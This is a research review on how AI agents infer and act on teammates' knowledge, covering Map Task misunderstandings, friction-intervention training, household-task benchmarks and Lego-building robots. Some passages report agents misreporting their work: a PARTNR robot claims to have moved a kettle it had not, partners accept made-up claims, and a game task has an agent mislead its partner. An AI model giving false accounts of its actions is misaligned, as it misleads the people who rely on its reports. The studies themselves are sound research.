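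| Landmark | References | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same on both maps | 8,330 | 18 | 0.2% |
| On both maps under different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,877 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

Duplicated landmarks account for nearly half of all misunderstandings. The copy that appears on both maps is always farther from the route, so the giver often means the copy missing from the follower's map.

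A person checked 504 of GPT-5's labels and found no errors in 94.4% of them. But GPT-5 could see both maps, which may have made it miss some misunderstandings. In one conversation, the giver mistook the end of the route for the start, which confused the pair for nearly half the session. GPT-5 missed the problem, and Li and colleagues suspect it treated the contradictions as noise because it could see both maps.

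Clearing up a misunderstanding once may not be enough. In another conversation, the giver mentioned "a vast meadow", meaning the lower of two, but the follower thought of the upper one. The follower described its location, the giver accepted this, and for a while both meant the upper meadow. When the giver later used the same words for the lower meadow again, the follower couldn't find it. Zhu and colleagues found that 39% of duplicated landmarks went from understood back to unsettled or misunderstood during a conversation, compared with 10% of landmarks that were the same on both maps. This happened even though pairs nearly always checked or clarified a change in someone's interpretation; the researchers found only 15 silent changes in the whole corpus. An agent at a Lego table should therefore remember that there are two blue blocks even after the directors have sorted out which one they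 mean.

### Does one map work better than two?

In their 2026 Map Task paper, Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could detect these problems in 200 references to landmarks. In 100, the landmark was duplicated and the two people had either misunderstood each other (43 cases) or failed to settle on a landmark (57). The other 100 were understood references to landmarks that were the same on both maps.

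GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.94 with only the giver's map and about 0.25 with both maps. The scores were 0.96 and 0.37 for Qwen3.6-35B, and 0.90 and 0.43 for Llama-4-Scout. The researchers concluded that having the right perspective matters more than having all of them.

However, the question was easier with the giver's map. The models only had to say whether the expression was ambiguous on that map, not whether the two people meant the same landmark. A program could have answered every question correctly by counting the names on the map, without reading the conversation.

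Zhu and colleagues added results for Qwen3.6 when they presented the work in August 2026, using the same question in every condition. The table shows the model's F1 scores.

| Question | Giver's map | Follower's map | Both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the expression ambiguous? | 0.950 | 0.167 | 0.626 |
| Do the two people mean different landmarks? | 0.413 | 0.113 | 0.370 |

On the second question, the advantage of the giver's map almost disappears. The published scores imply that Qwen3.6 found 25 of the 43 misunderstandings with the giver's map, 22 with both maps and only 4 with the follower's. A model that always answered "different" would have scored 0.354, so even the best of these results is poor. As with the two vans, the follower's map contained no sign of the problem.

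Li and colleagues also asked the same question throughout their test of vision-language models. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, did about equally well overall with both maps (an average F1 of 0.671) and with only the giver's map (0.669), and slightly worse with only the follower's (0.650). It caught 46% of the misunderstandings with both maps, 37% with only the giver's, 26% with only the follower's and 47% with no map. So there is little evidence that hiding a map from a model helps it detect misunderstandings. The improvement in the first test came from asking a simpler question.

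That question could still be useful as a warning. An agent that knows the giver has two vans can anticipate a misunderstanding before anyone speaks. But if it interrupted at every mention of a duplicated landmark, it would catch 115 of the 239 misunderstandings and interrupt 354 times when both people already meant the same thing.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a method closer to keeping a separate record for each person. A model identifies which landmark the words would refer to on the giver's map and on the follower's map, considering each map separately, and flags a problem if the landmarks differ. In a sample with 43 misunderstandings, the people resolved 13 within the next five references. With this method, both GPT-5 and the smaller Gemma-4-31B flagged all 13 before the people resolved them. When the models considered both maps together, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma flagged 5.

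The improvement for Gemma is promising, but the score doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every reference would also have caught all 13. The method also requires both maps, whereas an observer of the Lego puzzle would first have to infer the directors' pictures.

### Training an agent to make people pause

A friction intervention is a remark meant to make a group pause and check a belief on which its members may differ. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, call the situation that warrants one a frictive state, in which one person believes a claim that matters to the task and another sees evidence against it. The remark doesn't have to take a side. If two directors disagree about a corner, an agent could ask, "Are you both describing the same blue block?" The agent can ask this without knowing which director is right, because the question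 is useful either way.

Language models may not ask such questions by default. The simulated Lego builder, for example, almost never requested clarification. Recordings of people contain few examples to learn from. In DeliData, which contains typed discussions by 500 groups, each group averaged 3.46 probing remarks, or about one in every ten messages. Nath and colleagues found about four friction interventions per group in the Weights Task recordings, or roughly one in 60 utterances.

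The DeliData groups were solving a logic puzzle. They saw four cards, such as A, D, 4 and 7, and had to decide which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. Nothing on the other side of the 4 could break the rule, though it is a tempting choice.

To get enough training data, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o read sections of conversation, describe the conflict, write possible remarks and score them out of 10. Each training example has four parts:

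- x, the recent conversation.
- φ, a description of the conflicting beliefs in ordinary language, such as "Participant 1 thinks the green block weighs 20 grams, but Participant 2 thinks the scale showed more."
- f_w, the remark with the higher score.
- f_l, the remark with the lower score.

The card puzzle yielded 68,618 examples, many made by replacing cards with equivalent ones, and simulated Weights Task conversations yielded 56,698. Two people then judged 50 pairs of remarks from each task. They agreed very closely on which remark was better for the card puzzle (kappa = 0.92) and moderately for the Weights Task (0.58).

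The training method starts from an imagined contest between two models. One, π_φ, describes the conflict, and the other, π_f, writes a remark about it:

min over π_φ, max over π_f of E[P(f ≻ φ | x) − β · KL(π_f ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref)]

P(f ≻ φ | x) is the probability that an expert would prefer making the remark to leaving the conflict alone. KL measures how far each model has moved from the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the weight of this term. The second model is trained to write remarks that experts would prefer, while the first is trained to find descriptions of the conflict that make such remarks hard to write. This is meant to make the remarks address the actual disagreement instead of offering general advice.

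Nath and colleagues show that a single model, π, can learn both roles from the examples. Training compares how much more likely the better remark has become, relative to the worse one, since the start:

ΔR = log [π(f_w | φ, x) / π_ref(f_w | φ, x)] − log [π(f_l | φ, x) / π_ref(f_l | φ, x)]

A second quantity, ΔR′, is the same except that it leaves out φ. The model then learns by reducing

loss = (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

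The loss is 0 when ΔR + ΔR′ = 1/β. With β = 10, for example, the loss is 0 when each quantity is 0.05, meaning that the odds of the better remark over the worse one have risen by about 5%. Any further increase would raise the loss, so training does not push the model to exaggerate the difference. The term without φ seems useful because the finished agent receives only the conversation, not a description of the conflict. In another set of comparisons, the version with both terms usually did better than versions with only one.

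The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with this method and, separately, with three established ones. They used GPT-4o to compare remarks from each of these four versions with remarks from a version trained only to imitate good examples. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated each version's remark higher than the imitation-only version's.

| Training method | Card puzzle | Simulated Weights Task | Recorded Weights Task |
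|---|---|---|---|
| Friction framework | 75.7% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| DPO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| IPO | 70.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| PPO | 68.9% | 73.6% | 76.0% |

The new method's lead over DPO on the recorded conversations is within the margin of error. GPT-4o also wrote the training remarks, so it may have favoured models that had learned its style. A more basic limitation is that every training example compares two remarks, so the model learned which remark to make but had no examples in which saying nothing was best. Nath and colleagues call the question of when to intervene an open problem and warn that too much friction could bring a group to a halt. They suggest letting the agent speak only when a separate program flags the task as at risk, or at most once in a fixed number of utterances.

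### Do the groups do better?

A good remark helps only if the group uses it well. Suppose a group wants to turn over the A and 4 cards, and the agent suggests also turning over an odd number but doesn't mention that the 4 is unnecessary. The group may then choose A, 4 and 7, which is still wrong. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* tested the trained agents in whole conversations to account for such effects. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played the group members, and the agent made a remark in each of ten turns. Each agent took part in 50 conversations per task.

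Groups with the friction agent solved the card puzzle 48.5% of the time, compared with 41.8% for groups with the DPO agent, the next best. On the Weights Task, groups with the DPO agent agreed on slightly more claims about the blocks (5.7 against 5.1), but 16.6% of their shared claims were wrong, compared with 7.1% for groups with the friction agent. This supports the idea that slowing a group down can make what it agrees on more accurate, even if it agrees on less.

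The experiment also included groups whose members were told to acknowledge the agent's remarks but not act on them. Groups with the friction agent did better under these conditions. Their success on the card puzzle rose to 52.6%, and on the Weights Task they agreed on 8.3 claims, with 7.8% wrong. If the agent helped by giving good advice, telling members to ignore it should have reduced the benefit. Perhaps the remarks helped by making the simulated members explain themselves, or perhaps the instruction changed their behaviour in some other way. The main results don't include groups with no agent, so they show which agent did best but not whether having an agent was better than having none.

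### Agents and robots among people

There is much less evidence from real groups. In *A Methodological Framework for Capturing Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Learning*, 27 people did the Weights Task, in some sessions with an AI agent, then watched a video of their session and reported how they had felt. They most often chose "optimistic" (91 times), "curious" (82) and "confused" (66), and chose "frustrated" 19 times. But the study did not compare groups with and without the agent, so we can't tell whether the agent caused any of the confusion or frustration, or helped anyone find the right weights.

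In *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026) put two robots at a table with each of 24 groups of students, who had to agree on how to divide the rooms and rent of a shared flat. A language model followed the conversation, decided at each turn whether a robot should speak, and wrote an explanation of its decision. In half of the conditions, both robots encouraged agreement. In the other half, one robot challenged proposals, much as a friction agent would.

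The language model chose to intervene in 467 of 610 decisions (77%). Giving one robot the job of challenging people hardly changed this rate. When the robots had different jobs, the model chose the encouraging robot 158 times and the challenging one 83 times. Its most common explanations were that it was time to propose a final solution (106 times) and that people should be allowed to finish their thoughts (91 times).

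The second explanation suggests that a language model can at least apply the ordinary rule against talking over people. But the model wrote these explanations of its own decisions, and Spitale and colleagues are careful not to treat them as its actual reasoning. The explanations also can't show whether the students welcomed the robots' remarks. A robot that speaks at three-quarters of its opportunities may suit a discussion with two robots as full participants, but it would probably be tiresome while people are trying to build something. To measure how people feel about being interrupted, researchers would need to ask them about particular interruptions, and ideally compare remarks made during a pause with remarks made in the middle of someone's sentence.

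### When is an interruption worth it?

*Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2026) treats intervention as a risk management problem. One part of the framework determines whether and how to intervene, and another puts that decision into words.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that the builder has misunderstood an instruction and is about to place the wrong block. Let L be the time the group would lose by correcting the mistake later, and C the time an interruption takes. The group might notice the problem early without help, with probability r. If the agent speaks, the chance that the group avoids the mistake is s. The expected cost of silence is p(1 − r)L, and the expected cost of speaking is C + p(1 − s)L. The agent should therefore speak when

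p · (s − r) · L > C

The nine successful groups in the Lego recordings took about 13 seconds per block move. A wrong block that stays uncovered adds two moves, one to place it and one to remove it. If the builder puts other blocks on top, those have to come off and go back on as well. We assume that an interruption takes 10 seconds, that the group would notice the problem early 30% of the time without help, and that it would avoid the mistake 80% of the time with help.

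| Where the wrong block would end up | Extra moves | Time lost | The agent should speak if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| On top | 2 | 26 seconds | 78% |
| Under one other block | 4 | 51 seconds | 39% |
| Under two other blocks | 6 | 77 seconds | 26% |

An agent that is 50% sure of a misunderstanding should let it pass if the block will stay on top, because the mistake will be easy to fix later, but speak up if the builder is about to cover the block. If the group would never notice the mistake and would finish with the wrong structure, the loss is much greater, so even a small suspicion could justify a question.

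The same comparison shows why a general warning sign, such as a duplicated block, is often not enough to justify interrupting. In the Map Task, a reference to a duplicated landmark had a 12% chance of being misunderstood. If the same were true of duplicated blocks, an agent that knew only that there were two blue blocks should stay quiet in all three cases in the table. If the builder then reached towards the wrong side, and this were four times as likely after a misunderstanding as otherwise, the probability of a misunderstanding would rise to 35% by Bayes' rule. The agent should then speak if two more blocks are about to go on top.

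People may also stop listening to an agent that often interrupts them needlessly, and the 10 seconds don't include this effect. If it lowered s from 80% to 50%, the agent would have to be 65% sure, instead of 26%, to justify speaking about a block that two others were about to cover.

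## Acting on what teammates know

Once an agent has estimated what its teammates know, it can tell someone a fact, ask a question, look for itself, wait, or place a block. Telling helps if a teammate lacks a fact and will need it. Asking makes sense only if the agent can work out who has the answer. Looking takes up nobody else's time, but it shows only what is on the table, not what is on a director's tablet. Waiting is best when a teammate is about to supply the answer or do the job.

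Suppose a robot builder is 70% sure that a director wants a green block in the middle of a wall and 30% sure that it belongs on the left. As in the earlier example about interruptions, undoing a wrong placement takes 26 seconds and asking takes 10. Placing the block at once adds 0.3 × 26 = 7.8 seconds on average, which is less than asking. The robot could also hold the block over the middle for two seconds, as Clark and Krych's builders did. If the director corrects a wrong position nine times out of ten, this adds only 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 26 ≈ 2.8 seconds on average. But if the director is looking at a tablet and won't react, it adds 9.8 seconds, which is worse than placing the block at once. The best choice therefore depends on both what the director wants and where the director is looking.

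*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes a planner that makes this kind of comparison. It collects the assumptions in a language model's reasoning, such as where an object is or what a partner intends, and arranges them in a decision tree whose branches end in actions. It scores each branch by how likely its assumptions are, how much the action would help and how much effort it would take. On two simulated household benchmarks, agents with this planner did better than agents that relied on frequent messages.

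Actions can also change what others believe. In a game from *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), one agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to help or mislead a partner who doesn't. The two take turns acting and can talk only in every third round, so the partner has to learn mostly from the first agent's actions.

### Household tasks with private facts

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether language models act on what their teammates know. The benchmark has 300 tasks in simulated houses, nearly all for teams of two or three agents. Every task keeps some agents out of certain rooms and limits the number of messages, and more than half also restrict who can message whom. Each agent receives private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs on, but no advice about whom to tell. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals.

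Juneja and colleagues write K_a(φ) if agent a has seen that φ is true or learned it from a message. Suppose agent b puts a bowl on a table in a room that agent a cannot enter. Then

K_b(bowl on table)

holds at once, but

K_a(K_b(bowl on table))

holds only when a finds out that b knows. A third agent could need to know this about a, which adds another K. The benchmark stops at three levels.

A planning program can check whether such a goal is reachable by treating each piece of knowledge as an ordinary fact. When b sees the bowl, the program adds the fact that b knows where it is. When b sends a message, the program adds a fact about what a knows and leaves b with one fewer message to send. In the worked example, b sends one message about the bowl and another about knowing where the bowl is, although a person would learn both from the first.

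Juneja and colleagues also ran each task with all the private facts revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the team still failed. When they left this check out, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. The check makes it more likely that a failure in the real test comes from how agents handle private information rather than from an impossible task.

Seven models then attempted each task three times. After each attempt, the agents answered questions about what their teammates knew. The table shows the average success rate per attempt, the share of tasks that a team completed in all three attempts, and the average score on the questions.

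| Model | Standard: task | Standard: all three | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: all three | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 0% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0% | 44.2% |
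| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 0% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 0% | 36.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 40 tasks in each split, although the full splits contain 150. The last three models had incomplete runs, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures.

### How large is the gap between reporting and acting?

On the hard split, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the models answered the belief questions correctly 45% of the time on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know without being able to use it.

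Those two figures measure different things, since one requires three successes in a row and the other averages single attempts. By either measure, the models did much better on the questions than on the tasks in the hard split. On single attempts, they completed 5% of the tasks and scored 45% on the questions. When all three attempts had to be right, they completed none of the tasks and scored 16% on the questions.

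But the hard split was built largely from model failures. An AI agent wrote the tasks after studying examples, and 90% of its examples for the hard split were tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard split. The generator also normally kept a task only if a target model failed it with private information and passed it with full information. This process selected for tasks on which models act badly, but not for difficult belief questions. Those became easier, with the average score rising from 19% on the standard split to 45% on the hard one.

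On the standard split, the gap disappears. The seven models averaged 19% on both the tasks and the questions, and the four with complete runs averaged 28% on the tasks and 27% on the questions. Both Gemini models scored higher on the tasks than on the questions. If models generally understood their teammates and failed only at using that understanding, they should have scored higher on the questions.

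The questions came after the last action, so they could not have changed what the agents did. In some Director Task experiments, asking about the director's view did change what participants did. But an agent may have learned a fact too late to use it. In one task, agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew where the frame was, guessed that it belonged on cabinet 40, and sent agent 2 to put it there. Agent 0 worked on other things for 15 turns before sending agent 2 the right number. Agent 2 then knew where the frame belonged, but the episode was too close to its end for it to move the frame.

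Agent 0 mistakenly kept quiet when a teammate was likely to guess. In another task, agent 3 knew which table a glass belonged on and could message only agent 1. It tried to tell agent 0, but the simulator blocked the message and listed agent 1 as the only permitted recipient. Agent 3 then messaged agent 1 about a chest in the bedroom and tried to message agent 0 again. It never told agent 1 about the table.

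Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 of them to problems like these. In eight of the 40, an agent did its part but never made sure that the right teammate knew. However, success on the benchmark depends only on the physical state of the house. In the published example, an agent opened a fridge as required but told nobody, and its silence cannot have caused the failure. The agents were still looking for a bottle two turns before they stopped. The audit therefore shows that poor communication was common in failed attempts, but not that it caused 93% of them.

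Better evidence comes from a test in which the private facts could include instructions, such as whom to ask and where to pass on the answer. With these instructions, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Deciding what to say to whom was evidently a large part of the difficulty, though many teams still failed even with this help.

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of action, with 590 scenes involving scripted virtual people. For example, a person might come back to look for something that somebody else has moved. The model has to work out what the person believes and write a sequence of actions for a helpful robot. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 2.91% for its actions when it first wrote out what the robot saw and the beliefs and goals of both the robot and the person, compared with 0.82% when it went straight to a decision and 0.90% with ordinary step-by-step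 reasoning. Writing out the beliefs seems to have helped, but the test set had only about 118 scenes and all the scores are close to zero. Nine trained people did better than every model.

### When talking made teams worse

If agents act badly because they lack information, letting them talk should help. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) tested this with PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks for two agents. The agents, a four-legged robot and a simulated human, started in different rooms, and each built its own map of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. Only the simulated human could clean, fill or switch on objects, so many tasks required both agents.

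The researchers compared silent teams with teams that used one of two forms of dialogue. In the first, an agent had to spend a turn sending a message instead of acting. In the second, it could attach a message to any action without using an extra turn. The researchers also tried prompts that encouraged more talking. Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Form of dialogue | Tasks completed | Average progress | Both chose the same action | Messages per task |
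|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages took a turn | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.76 |
| Messages took a turn, talking encouraged | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 4.18 |
| Free messages | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.35 |
| Free messages, talking encouraged | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.15 |

The fourth column shows how often agents choosing at the same moment picked the same action and target. Dialogue almost eliminated these duplicate choices, yet teams completed fewer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large showed the same pattern, with success falling by 37 percentage points for Haiku and 5 for Mistral when sending a message took a turn. Lost turns can't fully explain the drop, because Sonnet's teams did even worse when messages didn't take a turn.

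Silent teams succeeded 71% of the time even though their choices nearly always matched, so matching choices can't have done much harm. Two agents who both decided to wait would even count as matching under the definition. The sample may also be smaller than the 80 tasks Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report, because all five success rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 51 and none does out of 80. If there were 51 tasks, silent teams completed 36 and teams whose messages took a turn completed 27.

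To find out what went wrong, the researchers measured how far the agents' maps overlapped. If V₀ and V₁ are the sets of things the two agents have seen, then

overlap = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

They also calculated the overlap in beliefs after adding to each agent's set everything its partner had mentioned. Suppose each agent has seen six things and four of these are the same, so the overlap is 4/8 = 0.50. If the robot mentions something that only it has seen, the overlap rises to 5/8 = 0.63. If it mentions something that neither has seen, the listener's set grows but the robot's doesn't, and the overlap falls to 4/9 = 0.44.

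When sending a message used up a turn, the agents' final overlap was 0.67 for what they had seen and 0.51 for what they believed. By this measure, talking had made their beliefs less alike. Neither agent had seen about two-thirds of the things they mentioned, and only 12% were known to the speaker and new to the listener. After the researchers removed the unseen items, dialogue raised the overlap by 0.19.

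Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the poor results on these unseen items, but the measure exaggerates the problem. An agent that mentions an unseen lamp may be repeating the instructions, which both agents received, yet the lamp still counts as a new belief for the listener but not for the speaker. Such items also appear in successful conversations. In one task, the robot reported that a toy pineapple and some toy food were side by side on a counter, and the measure classified one of the three (pineapple, food or counter) as unseen by both agents. Messages raised the team's completion of that task from a third to all of it.

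One failed conversation is more convincing. The agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put them all on a chair. At the first step, the robot reported that it had moved the kettle. The simulated human could not find the kettle but confirmed a step later that this part was complete. When the robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, its partner insisted that the job was done. After 34 messages the pair had accomplished nothing, while a silent team had made 83% progress. A belief record with the three stores from the Weights Task would have had the same problem, because one agent made a false claim and the other accepted it.

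### Observing, sharing and predicting

In an October 2026 study, Szlatincsán and colleagues also used PARTNR, with agents that could not send messages. They separated three kinds of help that earlier tests had often combined. Each kind could be on or off, which gave eight combinations for each of the four language models.

- With observation, an agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, such as "Picking apple_0", and also received what the partner could see at that moment.
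- With sharing, agents in the same room automatically exchanged everything they knew about the objects' positions and states. The simulator kept this information accurate but did not indicate who had supplied it.
- With prediction, an agent had to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The table gives results for the models with the highest and lowest success rates. Wasted effort is the share of actions that rearranged something unnecessarily. Every column except the last is for agents that made no predictions.

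| Model and help | Success | Wasted effort | Simulator steps | Success with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 82.3% | 38.2% | 3,857 | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, sharing | 82.2% | 34.8% | 2,951 | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, observation | 83.6% | 28.1% | 3,112 | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, both | 82.4% | 27.5% | 2,794 | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 60.9% | 62.3% | 4,214 | 55.0% |
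| Llama 3.1 8B, sharing | 54.3% | 69.6% | 4,914 | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, observation | 58.8% | 58.5% | 4,022 | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 62.3% | 58.5% | 3,781 | 57.2% |

Observation mainly reduced wasted effort, while sharing mainly saved time for the better models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behaved much like DeepSeek, finishing in 25% fewer steps with sharing. But sharing alone made the small Llama model worse on every measure. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect it could not tell why new objects had appeared in its records or whether its partner was already dealing with them. They suggest labelling each shared fact with its source, which a belief record for the Lego puzzle would also need. Each setting had only one run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

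An agent can know where everything is and still not know what to leave to its partner. When the researchers gave the two Llama models a complete and current map, their teams finished in 43% fewer steps. However, they still wasted 94% as much effort as before with the smaller model and 86% as much with the larger one.

Forced predictions hurt performance most when agents had the least information. They lowered DeepSeek's score by 7.1 points when it had no help and by 2.4 when it had both kinds. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents did not seem to be getting in each other's way. Szlatincsán and colleagues think agents sometimes left a job undone because they wrongly expected their partner to do it. A robot at the Lego table could make the same mistake by leaving a corner for someone who never intended to build it.

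Some of the predictions that counted as correct only named what the partner was already doing. An agent that saw its partner walking through the living room could name "navigate" and get credit, even if the partner's next action was to put down a cup. When only the next action counted, accuracy at naming the type of action fell by more than a third.

The two PARTNR studies have seemingly contradictory results on whether information from a partner helps, perhaps because the information differed in accuracy. Szlatincsán and colleagues' agents received correct facts from the simulator, while Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's wrote their own messages and often made things up. The studies also used different models, which makes their results hard to compare directly. CoBel-World's agents, which sent messages only when their plans seemed likely to conflict, show that agents can exchange some messages and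 still work well together.

### What happens with people

EnactToM and both PARTNR studies tested only teams of AI agents. The simulated human in PARTNR was another language model, and the people in *MindPower* followed scripts. A person would probably object if a robot reported moving a kettle that was still on the kitchen counter, and would notice when a partner had stopped helping.

A robot designed to complete as many subtasks as possible might leave a person with all the awkward ones. In Szlatincsán and colleagues' tests, the robot completed more than half of the subtasks in all 32 combinations of model and help, but it usually finished first and left its simulated human partner working alone. Only the simulated human could do some jobs, such as cleaning a cup after the robot had moved it.

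The evidence from people is mostly about how they feel about the agent. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, human partners considered the planner's selective messages more efficient and trustworthy. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people rated robots that reasoned about human beliefs as more helpful, socially competent and trustworthy. It also cites work in which a robot's explanations failed to improve people's understanding or decisions, so people can think well of a robot that doesn't improve the team's work. Fu and colleagues, however, measured how much people got done in a cooking game.

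### When the robot drops the block

An agent that understands its teammates perfectly can still put a block in the wrong place. Both PARTNR studies avoided this problem by having the simulator carry out each movement without error. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) includes it in a benchmark where language models build Lego structures with two simulated robot arms. The model chooses how to approach, grip and release each brick, and checks the result through cameras on the arms' wrists.

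For each of the 20 target structures, the model received the target, written building steps and a parts list, so it had no private views to infer. A build passed only if every brick was within 3 mm and 10 degrees of its proper position, all the studs connected correctly, and the structure stayed stable after the arms let go.

The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software, passed 50% of the time. Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code passed 25%, and every other combination passed between 0 and 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra passed only 10% with a different program, Pi, so the software that relayed commands and images made a big difference. The puzzle's large blocks might leave more room for error, but real arms would add problems that the simulation leaves out.

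The models also had trouble using both arms. In the benchmark's two-armed tasks, they used both arms in 15 of 50 cases and failed in seven of those 15. GPT-6's two failures were collisions. In four of Opus 5's five failures, one arm did not properly support or align a piece for the other, and in the fifth the arms acted in the wrong order. A single model controlled both arms and knew what each was supposed to do, so coordination can fail even when nobody has private information.

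The models also had trouble detecting and repairing accidents. When bricks moved unexpectedly, GPT-6 recovered in four of ten cases and Opus 5 in five of ten. (The reported outcomes don't add up to ten for either model.) In one case, Opus 5 retrieved a base brick that had flipped over, put it back upside down and kept building on top of it. In another, GPT-6 detected that two bricks had drifted about 21 mm, but treated this as minor settling and kept using their old positions.

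An accident like this can look exactly like a misunderstanding to a director across the table. Suppose a builder misunderstands 10% of instructions and then always puts the block in the wrong place. If the builder is a person whose hand slips on 1% of placements, there is a 92% chance that a misplaced block came from a misunderstanding. If the builder is a robot that slips on 20% of placements, the chance is only 36%. A director who is used to working with people would probably explain the instruction again, even though the robot more likely understood it and slipped.

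The robot can prevent this by telling people that the block slipped, because it alone knows what it was trying to do, but it has to notice the slip first. If the robot's record shows the green block in the middle when the block has slid to the left, a director's objection will seem to conflict with the director's own instruction. The robot might conclude that it and the director mean different things by "the middle", and change a correct estimate of the director's view to explain its own mistake. The robot should check where the block is before revising that estimate.

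## What a test of an embodied teammate should measure

The outcome of a building task is weak evidence about whether the robot knew what its teammates knew. A team can finish a Lego wall because its directors were patient with a confused robot, or fail because a robot that understood everyone dropped a block. A fair test would check the robot's beliefs about each person during the task, and whether its presence helped them.

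### One session, turn by turn

The Lego puzzle suits such a test because the researchers choose the three pictures, so they know from the start what each director can see. Suppose a robot replaces the builder and works with three human directors who have never worked with it before. The robot has cameras and microphones but no access to the target, and the group has 20 minutes. A turn ends when the robot places or removes a block, or after 30 seconds if it does neither, so long hesitations also count as turns.

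At the end of each turn, software saves a record of what happened:

| What the software logs | What the researchers score |
|---|---|
| Who spoke, what they said and where each person was looking | Usefulness of the robot's questions, each person's share of the talk |
| The board, and every move that would bring it closer to the target | Progress on the structure, quality of the robot's move |
| The robot's probability, for each person and each fact, that the person knows the fact | Accuracy about each person, calibration, speed of revision |
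| What the robot thinks each person believes about the others' knowledge | Accuracy about beliefs about beliefs |
| Time the robot spent computing, moving and waiting | Time |

*CRAFT* also checks moves against the target, but it gives its builder some of the good moves as suggestions. In this test, only the researchers would see those moves.

Software can save a robot's beliefs directly if its designers gave it an explicit belief record. With a language model, researchers have to ask, and the question can change what the model does next. Moving the question to another part of the conversation doesn't solve this. Guo and colleagues found that asking three GPT models what the director could see raised wrong choices by 28 to 95 percentage points when the question came in a separate, earlier turn, and by 19 to 63 points when it came after the request to move a block. Juneja and colleagues asked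 their questions at the end of each task, which keeps the questions from affecting the agent's actions but doesn't show what it believed when it acted. A better method is to copy the agent at the end of each turn, question the copy and then delete it, so that the agent doing the task never receives the questions.

The tablets show what each director could have known at the start, but directors misread pictures and learn about the other walls as they talk. Researchers can't copy a director and question the copy while the work continues, so in half of the sessions the group would pause every three minutes while each director privately marks which blocks they are sure of and which they think the others know about. The other half would have no pauses, so the researchers could see how much the interruptions changed the work.

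### Scoring each person separately

Suppose each director knows nine facts, one for each square of a wall, and no two directors know the same fact. Together they know 27. An agent credits all three directors with all 27 facts. If the researchers combine the three lists before scoring, the agent has listed 27 facts and the group knows all of them, so its Dice score (the overlap of the two sets) is 1.0. But for any one director, the agent has listed 27 facts and the director knows only nine:

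2 × 9 / (27 + 9) = 0.5

| What the agent believes | Score for the group's pooled knowledge | Score for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Each director knows their own nine facts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every director knows all 27 facts | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Each director knows the nine facts on the next director's wall | 1.0 | 0 |

The pooled score is perfect for both the second and third sets of beliefs. Yet an agent with the second set has no reason to ask one director rather than another, or to pass on anything it hears, and an agent with the third would send every question to someone who couldn't answer.

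In the real puzzle, neighbouring walls share corners, so the pictures cover 21 positions instead of 27. An agent that assumed everyone knew the colours of all 21 would score 0.6 for each person. It would also seem to improve during the session, because the directors gradually describe their walls to each other, which makes that assumption more accurate. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for facts that nobody has said aloud yet.

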